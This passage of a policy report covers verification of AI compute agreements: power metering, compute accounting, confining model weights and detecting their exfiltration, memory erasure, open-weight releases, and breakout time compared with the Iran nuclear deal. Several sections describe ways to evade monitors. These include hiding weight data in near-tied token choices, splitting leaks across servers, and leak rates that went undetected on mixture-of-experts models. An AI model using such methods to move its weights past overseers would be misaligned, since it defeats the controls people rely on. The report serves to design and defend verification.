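Meters can also help to reveal undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's power use with what its declared chips should need. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW. At that rate, a site with 100,000 declared H100s should draw about 120 MW, and an extra 6 MW would be enough to run 5,000 more.

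Cameras and seals protect the other equipment. A camera can show whether anyone has removed a chip or bypassed a tap, and a broken seal shows that somebody has opened a case. Baker and colleagues would also borrow the IAEA's practice of inspecting a building during construction to check for hidden rooms. Cankaya does not expect seals alone to stop a capable government, and assumes that guards, cameras or sensors will protect the equipment for as long as it is in use.

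The table separates what has to run without a break from what people or audit computers can examine occasionally.

| Part | What runs continuously | What someone examines from time to time | What exists in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Hashing of all traffic | The data behind a random sample of hashes | Taps in stock exchanges and telephone networks; pilots for AI |
| Power sensors | Measurement | Stored readings | Ordinary meters; laboratory tests on single chips |
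| Cameras, guards and seals | Surveillance of people, cables and the perimeter | Footage, seals and randomly chosen equipment | Cameras in most data centres; tamper-evident ones at nuclear sites |
| Audit environment | Nothing | The sampled computations | A pilot on one rack; simpler devices for checking warheads |

Most of the components are therefore available, but nobody has combined them into a system that has withstood attack by a hostile government. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two early attempts. Amodo is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to break the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*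 estimates that a small team could develop a demonstration tap in a few months. But Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field as in its infancy and short of people, money and coordination.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Audits test the work that an operator declares. Compute accounting tests whether the declared work adds up to everything the chips did. If a share ε of the chips' time remains unexplained, the gap could hold

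G = ε · N · a · u · t

where N is the number of chips, a each chip's peak FLOP per second, u the utilization and t the length of the accounting period in seconds. The example cluster has 100,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and runs at 40 per cent utilization, so it does about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If 5 per cent of that is unexplained, the gap could hold about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit the verifier is checking. A gap of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is too small for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but large enough for about 60 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The table shows the share of a year's computation that a single prohibited run would use. The unexplained share has to stay well below these figures.

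| Size of the prohibited run | 100,000 chips | 1.7 million chips (roughly OpenAI at the end of 2025) | 40 million chips (roughly the world) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.08 per cent | 0.005 per cent | 0.0002 per cent |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 0.002 per cent |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79 per cent | 5 per cent | 0.2 per cent |

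A fixed percentage therefore becomes less useful as the number of chips grows, just as a 1 per cent measurement error matters more at a large reprocessing plant than at a small one. Five per cent of the world's chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day and a half. The gap also accumulates from year to year. An operator that used the same unexplained 5 per cent of the 100,000-chip cluster to train one model would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 months, even if each annual account looked acceptable.

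It also matters whether the unexplained time is concentrated on the same chips. An operator would find it difficult to train in an unexplained 5 per cent made up of short pauses between jobs on many different chips. But the verifier has a reason to inspect if the same 5,000 chips are unaccounted for all year.

To measure the gap, the verifier needs to know how long the chips ran and how long the declared work should have taken. Electricity meters can supply a good estimate of the running time. For the declared work, Baker and colleagues' simplest method is

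chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × utilization)

Choosing the utilization is difficult because it can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the meters record 69 million chip-hours, which is what the run takes at 40 per cent utilization. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent, the declared run accounts for all the chip-hours. But if the operator can secretly reach 50 per cent, the declared run takes only 56 million chip-hours, and the other 14 million are enough for a hidden run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

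The verifier can close this loophole by assuming 50 per cent for every operator. An honest operator that reaches only 40 per cent would then appear unable to account for 20 per cent of its chip time. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators become more efficient, perhaps for a fee, since this would lower their costs. Between rival states, such help would amount to technology transfer, although the possible gains are limited because good training runs already reach about 50 per cent.

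Another method estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. Its error comes instead from variation in the energy used per operation, which depends on the type of chip, the number format, the temperature and how often the chip fetches data from memory. Developers also repeat some calculations during training instead of storing the results, so the chips do more operations than the model needs. An agreement would have to cap this extra work or count it. Under a third method, an hour of chip time counts as explained only if its detailed power pattern matches the declared work. The methods are harder to evade when used together, since a trick that saves chip time may change the power pattern.

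The declared FLOP also have to be genuine. An operator could pad its account with calculations the chips never did, so the verifier has to repeat part of the declared work and check the code for pointless operations. Cankaya describes a more direct test for chips that the operator says are idle. The verifier fills their memory with random data, which leaves no room for a model, and then asks for pieces of the data at unpredictable moments.

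Baker and colleagues think that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate substantial errors. By the figures in the table, such agreements would set limits near the size of the largest current training runs, and would preferably keep accounts for individual clusters rather than whole countries. Verifying a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require an accuracy that nobody has demonstrated.

### How much of the monitoring has to be continuous

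Researchers disagree about whether continuous monitoring should be the main way to verify an agreement or one check among several. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) draws on an Uppsala University database of arms-control agreements, covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. International organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members should rely primarily on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections to follow up anomalies. It also argues that some anomalies should trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a state that has a powerful ally.

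The ratio reflects what negotiators chose, not how many violations each method caught. The staffing argument may be stronger. According to the same article, inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that cannot afford many such engineers has a good reason to automate routine work.

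However, the article's proposed network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteer. These sources could draw attention to a suspicious site but could seldom show what its chips were computing. In the same Uppsala series, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements for the intensity of their verification, with START, New START and the INF Treaty highest. Wan and colleagues attribute these high scores mainly to political symmetry, since each superpower had the same incentive and ability to demand rigorous checks. For AI, they expect reporting duties and agreed triggers to be more feasible than deep access to systems and training data.

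Daley wants records made continuously or at least during training, because discovering a prohibited model after somebody has copied it is too late to warn other governments. Baker and colleagues would combine technical measures, including network taps that could log random samples of traffic rather than all of it, with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which need no recording devices. They consider the human sources simple enough to use soon, whereas a determined government could probably get around the technical measures until researchers have made substantial progress.

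Human sources can reveal a finished run because the people who worked on it remember it. OpenAI's public list for GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. A government could instead choose 30 loyal people and watch them closely. If each had a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting, the overall chance would be only 6 per cent. If AI systems took over more of the research, there would be even fewer witnesses.

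Governments can make whistleblowing safer. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, employers would regularly send relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls, for visits of equal length, so that nobody could tell which of them were whistleblowers. Staff could also check their employer's declarations there and point out anything false.

Verification needs methods from both sides of this dispute. An engineer may know that a secret run took place but probably could not prove that it used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 9 × 10²³. Power readings and hashes can help settle that question, but only if they were recorded during the run. Recording therefore has to be continuous wherever an agreement depends on measuring the amount of computation. Interviews, visits and reviews of the records can be periodic, if they happen often enough to allow a timely response.

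### What monitoring gives away

The political objection to monitoring predates AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show whether a state is complying, but that the same access can expose weaknesses its rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. A state is better off without an agreement if the danger from this exposure outweighs the agreement's benefit.

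Daley applies this to data centres, where a single cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A missile silo has one purpose, so inspecting it reveals little about the rest of the economy. By measuring a cluster's utilization and traffic, however, an inspector could learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support military work. Even brief compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and the verifier could store them and analyse them years later with better AI.

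Daley expects a self-reinforcing cycle in which a state that fears espionage restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access. Better monitoring technology can then make an agreement harder to reach.

The technical reply is to let the verifier test a claim without seeing the data behind it, which a Lawfare article calls privacy-preserving computation. In Cankaya's system, the weights, code and users' messages never leave the data centre, and the operator sees every hash and verdict before the verifier does. A rigged computer could still leak information by refusing to agree with the others, with each refusal conveying up to one bit, so Cankaya would limit the number of faults. The audit room needs stricter protection than the rest of the site because the verifier's own computers handle secrets there,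 and even a few leaked bits might matter.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method of proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data, could eventually remove the need for the verifier's computers in the data centre. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. That is very slow, but the method is usable if only a sample of requests is proved. In a fleet of 200,000 chips serving such models, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent sure that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. These figures apply to running a finished model, not training one, and the method does not yet exactly reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips.

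This reply is fairly convincing for the contents of a computation, but weaker for the patterns around it. Compute accounting works only if the verifier learns roughly how many chips a site has and how heavily it uses them, which is part of what Daley expects states to protect. Baker and colleagues would reduce the exposure by having inspectors read the sensors on site under supervision, as the IAEA does, and by letting the operator take apart a random sample of the sensors. The inspectors would still learn some of this information about the site's chips and their use.

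Daley wants monitoring systems to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected state can check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. He calls it conjecture whether this can work against a hostile government. He proposes that both sides test candidate systems together, for leaks as well as missed violations, before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists took two decades to do this for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin with separate national or unofficial exercises.

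## Model weights as copyable files

Monitoring that accounts for every hour of a data centre's chip time can still fail to detect that someone has copied the model weights those chips produced. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged and where inspectors expect to find it.

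Inspectors therefore can't keep an inventory of weights as they did of missiles. An extra copy needs no factory and has no serial number. Missing one copy also matters far more than missing one missile, because whoever holds the hidden copy can make a thousand more.

Copying is itself an event, so inspectors could try to catch it in progress. If W is the size of the file in bits and B the speed of the link in bits per second, copying takes

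t = W/B

A terabyte crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes, or takes about 12 days at one megabyte per second. Even an inspector who saw the transfer might not recognize it as a violation, because operators copy weights whenever they load a model onto more chips or make a backup. A company that serves a model from twenty data centres has at least twenty lawful copies.

No search can establish how many copies of a model's weights exist, but a verifier can check whether the weights have stayed in a facility since they were made, whether a given device still holds them, which model a monitored cluster is running, and whether large-scale use takes place on known chips.

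### Keeping weights in one building

Scher and Thiergart point out that many rules on the use of AI require the verifier to know about every running copy of a model. One approach they find promising is to keep the weights in a highly secure data centre and monitor it closely. The monitoring has to begin before the weights exist, because inspectors who arrive a day after training ends can't tell whether someone has already taken a copy.

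After that, the record must have almost no gaps. A recorder that is 99.9 per cent reliable misses nine hours a year, which is long enough to send a terabyte out about 40 times over a 10-gigabit link. Such gaps are much less dangerous on a slower link. If the building's only connection carried one megabyte per second, the recorder would have to fail for 12 days before a whole copy could leave.

Limits on outbound data work whatever method the violator uses. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have taken more than that, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. The limit has to apply to the whole data centre because a violator could split the model weights across many servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a leak in which 10,000 servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the file.

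Text needs little capacity, so a lawful service can operate under a strict limit on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues assume an average message of two kilobytes, so one megabyte per second carries 43 million answers a day. Text also usually compresses better than weights, so an operator who compresses the answers can accept a tighter limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests letting the most capable models send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text. Images and video need much more capacity. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) suggests separating the servers that hold the language model from those that add other media, so that only text has to leave the language model's servers.

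Weights can also be compressed, as the title of that paper implies, so any limit needs a margin. If a violator compressed the file to a quarter of its size, the 12 days would become three.

A slow link also has the benefit of hindering training runs spread over many sites. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but very slow ones to everything else. Such a group could answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently take part in one of these runs.

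Outbound limits can't replace searches of people and equipment at the door, which are unusually demanding here because a single failure is enough.

### Data hidden in a model's answers

An operator could disguise weights as ordinary answers by encoding pieces of the file in the choice of words. A verifier can look for this by regenerating the answers and checking for mismatches, since a model's answers are largely repeatable. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a piece of text), and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a short seed. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can repeat the pick. Some mismatches occur without any cheating, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked. An operator could also hide data in the choice between such tokens.

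Rinberg and colleagues calculated the most information that could be hidden in the mismatches their test would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, this limit was less than 0.5 per cent of what unchecked text could carry. If W is the size of the weights, B is the rate of outbound traffic and φ is the share of that traffic that can carry hidden data, leaking the weights takes a time of W/(φB).

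| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leak, outputs unchecked | Time if at most 0.5 per cent can be hidden data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 44 hours |
| 1 terabyte per day | 1 day | 200 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 6 years |

A model that took six years to leak would probably be obsolete by the time the leak was complete. But Rinberg and colleagues designed their test for a company that fears an intruder has taken over its servers. They assume that the logs are honest, the computer running the checks is trustworthy, the choice of what to check is random and secret, and the weights have no other way to leave. Under a treaty, the company or its government may be the one trying to get a copy of the weights out, and it supplies the logs and knows the seeds.

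A patient violator could also leave too little evidence in any one answer to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore add up evidence over many answers. A simplified version of their rule is

Eⱼ = Eⱼ₋₁ · [1 + λ(A − q)]

The evidence E starts at 1. A is 1 if the latest answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ sets how much each answer counts. With q = 0.2 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies E by 2.6 and a clean one multiplies it by 0.6. When the answers are honest, the expected value of E never exceeds 1. If cheating raised the share of suspicious answers to one half, E would typically pass the alarm level of 200 after about 24 answers. The full method keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent,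 however long monitoring lasts.

In tests on four models, this method always caught a cheating server that didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Results were mixed against a server that knew the seed and could restrict itself to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the method detected every leak of about 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it detected none, even at 0.030 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its weights for each token. Both mixture-of-experts models tested produced more innocent mismatches, and most frontier models are of this type.

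Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried an alarm that used Rinberg and colleagues' categories and went off at the first token the test classed as dangerous. Within 250 answers, it had gone off on at least 98 per cent of honest streams. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately not specified how to combine results over time, so the finding is evidence against this simple alarm but not against their limit on leaks.

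A few hundredths of a bit per token adds up quickly in a large cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At 0.1 bits per token, an operator could leak hidden data at 40 megabits a second, or a terabyte in less than three days. At the 0.030 bits per token that went undetected, a terabyte would take about eight days. These are worst cases, because the operator would have to manipulate every answer and an accomplice would have to collect them all. A verifier could also check far more than 250 answers, which might expose some of the slower leaks.

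The better remedy is to remove the innocent mismatches. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that a verifier can exactly reproduce the numbers that common software computes on Nvidia chips if it knows the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so the verifier would not need identical chips. It has exactly reproduced a small model's calculations, but not yet those of a mixture-of-experts model.

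Exact reruns can rule out hidden data only if the seeds come from a source the operator can't influence, because an operator who could choose among seeds could send a message through the choice.

Even a perfect output check finds a leak only after some data have left. The 200,000-chip cluster could fit a terabyte of crudely disguised weights into about 20 minutes of output. A check the next morning would prove the violation but could not bring the file back. If the outbound link were limited to one megabyte per second, less than a tenth of the file would have left by that morning. Output checks therefore work best with outbound limits, which give inspectors time to act on what the checks find.

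### Proving that a device is empty

A treaty might require a party to delete a prohibited model, or to clear its chips before selling them. Inspectors can't see into a chip's memory, and they can't rely on the owner's software to report its contents. They can instead use a proof of secure erasure, which works like the test for idle chips described earlier. The verifier fills the memory with known data, then requests random pieces of it and allows very little time for each reply. If the device has kept a tenth of its memory for something else, 44 requests have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it.

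*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) dates the first software method of this kind to 2010. The verifier had to send as much random data as the memory could hold. In later methods, the verifier sends a short seed from which the device calculates the rest, but each had a drawback. In one from 2011, the amount of computation grew with the square of the memory size, and a faster one from 2014 guaranteed the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven methods on three small microcontrollers, each with less than half a megabyte of memory, and found that all were feasible but none was best in every setting.

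A device can defeat such a test if another machine stores the data and answers for it, so most early methods required the device to be cut off from any such helper. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that the test also works if the device's connection to the helper is slow.

*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports tests of a memory-wiping method on a server with H200 chips, carried out for the engineering firm Amodo. The device had one millisecond to answer the verifier's request for a piece of the data, because with more time a cheating device could discard the data and recalculate the piece. The server's main processor could do about 40,900 steps of the calculation in a millisecond, so the test used data that take at least 65,536 steps to recreate. By extrapolation, erasing the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's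 newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Including the tray's 15 terabytes of disks could take more than 24 hours, because disks are slow to write.

All the memory also has to be full at the same time, or the operator could move the weights from one device to another ahead of the test. A small part of the memory has to hold the software that runs the erasure. samdorey expects to get this below one gibibyte per system, which is negligible for one tray. But a thousand trays could together hold a terabyte model in that space, so in a large cluster inspectors would have to examine this reserved memory as well.

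Confirming that weights have been erased from a declared cluster gives inspectors no evidence about copies on other devices. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a secret copy elsewhere, they should think the same after the cluster passes, because it would pass whether or not that copy exists. Inspectors could disprove a claim of complete deletion by finding one hidden copy, but they cannot prove it however many empty devices they check. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges of verifying AI agreements.

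The test is much more informative if the weights were confined from the start. If inspectors have an unbroken record showing that no copy ever left a building, and every device in it then passes the test at the same time, they have good grounds to believe that the model no longer exists. Even then, a developer who kept the data and code could train the model again. If training took 29 days on the 100,000-chip cluster, deletion would delay the developer by about a month unless the agreement also controlled the chips.

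### Which model is running, and on how many chips

Claims about what is present are easier to verify. If an operator has promised to run only a model that passed safety tests, the reruns that detect hidden data can also show whether it has substituted another model. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares an operator's answers with those of a trusted copy using the same seed. With 300 tokens of output, the test distinguished almost perfectly between the declared model and a version with weights rounded to 4 bits.

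Cankaya's exact reruns can also detect a change in chips or software, because both affect the pattern of rounding. A few dozen server processors could rerun 3,200 randomly chosen answers of typical length every day, enough for a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator who used a different setup for one answer in a thousand.

These methods let a treaty restrict which models run in monitored data centres, one of the uses Cankaya intends for the monitoring system described earlier. They can't be used to detect a copy running elsewhere, so for that the verifier has to rely on a register of the chips such a copy would need. Baker and colleagues aim their scheme at the use of thousands of chips for several months, which covers mass deployment but deliberately leaves out smaller activities.

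How much a register of chips leaves out depends on what makes the model dangerous. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. With 80 gigabytes of memory each, these would have just enough to hold a terabyte model. At 2,000 tokens per chip per second and 600 tokens per answer, they would produce about 4.6 million answers a day, or 460,000 at a tenth of that speed. Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of a 200,000-chip cluster, so the register would still prevent a state from secretly running a model across its whole economy. It would do little against someone who needed only a few answers, such as instructions for making a weapon.

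### Weights that anyone can download

No one can confine a model's weights once the developer publishes them. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the file-sharing site Hugging Face. The files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), so a download takes about 21 minutes on a 10-gigabit link. Willison found seven providers already offering the model through one marketplace. The Standard called it the largest open-weight model in the world and reported that demand surged within 48 hours (*Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, 2026). Anyone can also train the model further, which changes the file's hash, so a verifier can't find altered copies by searching for the original hash.

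Moonshot kept some control through the licence. Companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement before they can use K3 commercially. Moonshot may be able to enforce this because such businesses are large and visible, but it cannot know what people do with private copies. A treaty could similarly forbid large data centres to run a published model, and inspectors could check compliance by rerunning samples, but they could not recall the copies already made.

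Detection of a restricted model is therefore timely only if it happens before release. Inspectors would have to intervene during training, or the agreement would have to require approval before publication. Governments have shown little interest in either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. In October the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

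Open releases also limit what confining closed models can achieve. Mozilla estimates that the best open models match the best closed ones about four months later. If that gap persisted, guarding a closed model perfectly would keep its abilities scarce for about four months. An agreement meant to keep them scarce for longer would also have to cover open developers.

### Seed cultures and stockpiles

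Biological weapons pose a similar problem. A state that destroys tonnes of a bacterial agent can keep a small vial and grow more. A bacterium that divides every hour can in principle multiply a millionfold in 20 hours, so a state with a small stockpile could soon have a large one. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans such weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats.

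Smallpox samples are the closest parallel to confined weights. After the disease was eradicated, the World Health Organization asked laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially held the virus. In 2014, workers clearing out a storeroom near Washington found vials from the 1950s that had been forgotten rather than hidden, and some still contained live virus. A developer that tried to delete every copy of a model could just as easily overlook a backup.

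In some respects, model weights are harder to control than microbes. A microbial culture has to be physically transported and may die on the way, while a weights file can be sent across the world in minutes, and every copy is identical to the original.

Model weights differ from dangerous microbes in the equipment needed to make and use them. Many such microbes occur in nature, and thousands of ordinary factories use the equipment for growing them to make vaccines, enzymes and beer. Training a large AI model takes a great many specialized chips, as does using it on a mass scale, and those chips come from a few factories. A treaty on AI therefore has two opportunities that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. It can try to stop the first copy from being made, and it can limit how widely anyone uses a leaked copy.

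## Limiting chips to slow a prohibited training run

An agreement can make the first copy of a prohibited model harder to produce by leaving each party too few chips to train it quickly. A party could still break the rules, but other governments would have longer to notice and respond. Nuclear specialists use **breakout time** to mean the time a party would need to complete a prohibited act after deciding to stop complying. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is the best-known attempt to lengthen breakout time by limiting stocks.

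### One year instead of two or three months

Uranium for a bomb must have a far higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Iran raises that share with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), American negotiators were told to seek a breakout time of one year and keep it there for a decade or more.

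The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* describes the limits Iran accepted. In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges, of which about 10,200 were enriching uranium. For ten years, the agreement limited it to enriching with 5,060, all of the oldest type. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent, a level typical of power station fuel, and keep no more than 300 kg of it, about a quarter of what one bomb would require after further enrichment. Together these limits raised the breakout time from two or three months to more than 12 months.

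The calculation resembles the one for a training run. If W is the enrichment work needed for one bomb, N the number of centrifuges and s the work each does in a year, then

breakout time = W/(N · s)

The Washington Institute puts the enrichment work required, W, at about 5,000 units and the American estimate of each centrifuge's annual output, s, at 0.9 to 1.0 units. If s is 1.0, 5,060 centrifuges need just under a year. With Iran's own figure of 0.66, they need 18 months. An outsider estimating the length of a training run faces the same uncertainty about chip utilization.

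The limit on uranium mattered as much as the limit on centrifuges. The Washington Institute calculated that, before the agreement, 9,000 centrifuges would have needed six or seven months to reach breakout starting from natural uranium, but only three if Iran fed them its stock of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. Negotiators could therefore trade a larger stockpile for fewer centrifuges without changing the breakout time.

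A year's warning is useful only if someone notices the breakout when it begins. Inspectors had daily access to the enrichment plants, and instruments measured enrichment levels in real time. Iran stored surplus centrifuges under electronic seals that would alert the IAEA to tampering. It also agreed to continuous monitoring of its centrifuge production for 20 years and of its uranium mines and mills for 25. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank critical of the agreement, warns that a breakout time below two months could leave too little time to detect a breakout and respond effectively.

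The one-year estimate covered only declared plants. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that the US government thought Iran more likely to make bomb material at secret plants. To do that, Iran would have had to replace its whole supply chain in secret, which is why the monitoring extended to mines and workshops.

### How inspectors lost track

The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021, Iran ended the additional monitoring. The agency's equipment stayed in place for a time, but inspectors could not reach it when they needed to. According to a passage quoted by Crisis Group, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board that confidence in continuity of knowledge was declining.

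Iran removed the equipment in June 2022. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency can never restore its record of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran made. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants, where Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges by June 2025. In the stock account used for missiles, they could count part of S₁ but no longer knew A, the additions. They could not tell whether Iran had made other centrifuges and put them elsewhere.

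By March 2022 the breakout time had fallen to as little as a week, according to the Congressional Research Service. An inspection that met the IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium could therefore have come three weeks too late.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. The agency estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent, which would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency had verified all but 8 kg of this material.

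Inspectors have a better chance of restoring the uranium record than the centrifuge record, because they have a recent figure to compare with a new measurement. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that restoring the record would require a report from Iran and verification by the agency. If inspectors found 300 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, they would know that about 141 kg was missing, but they might not be able to tell whether it was under rubble or someone had taken it.

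By late February 2026 inspectors had returned to every declared site that the strikes had missed, except a power station in early construction, but Iran had not let them into any of the bombed sites. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, and activity at the damaged enrichment plants. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) states that the agency could not confirm the purpose of the work at the damaged sites without access.

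The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. Since then, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), published in June, lists the size of Iran's uranium stockpile and the number of its centrifuges among the things the agency cannot verify.

The agency's November report adds that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing started. The report also says that the agency cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At a board meeting on 19 November, the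 United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The strikes seem to have delayed a possible bomb only modestly. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need nine months to build a complete weapon, and afterwards they raised the estimate to a year. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that the 2026 war did not change that estimate. Part of the reason may be that uranium already enriched to 60 per cent needs relatively little further work.

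### Ten times fewer chips

The formula T = H/(N · a · u) gives the breakout time for a training run. A party with 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example needs 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If an agreement limits the party to 10,000 chips, the same run takes 289 days.

The longer run is much easier to catch. A single visit on a random day of the year has a 79 per cent chance of falling within it, compared with 8 per cent for the 29-day run. If inspectors come every 30 days, they make at least eight visits early enough to leave other governments 30 days to respond before training ends. Even with only a 30 per cent chance of recognizing the run on each visit, they have a 94 per cent chance of finding it in time. A government that needed 30 days to respond would be too late to stop the 29-day run even if inspectors found it on the first day. Limiting a stock can therefore make an event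 last long enough for periodic inspections to work.

But the party would need 289 days only if it had no other advantage. The table shows how much less time it might need with other advantages.

| Situation of a party that may use 10,000 chips | Time for what was originally a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| No other advantage | 289 days |
| It starts from a model with half the training done | 145 days |
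| It also uses 20,000 undeclared chips | 96 days |
| It starts two years later, and better algorithms have cut the computation threefold each year | 32 days |
| All three advantages together | 5 days |
| None of the three, but it seizes a million monitored chips | 3 days |

**Better algorithms.** If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a tenfold cut in chips loses its effect in about two years. An even lower limit would delay the run by less than the formula suggests, because the violator could wait for better algorithms before starting. With 1,000 chips, a run that began at once would take almost eight years. If the violator waited two years, training would take 11 months, and the run would be finished in less than three years overall.

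Iran gained a similar advantage from experience. American officials said that returning to the 2015 limits would no longer have produced a one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to operate more advanced centrifuges. Iran would have kept that knowledge even if it had given up the machines.

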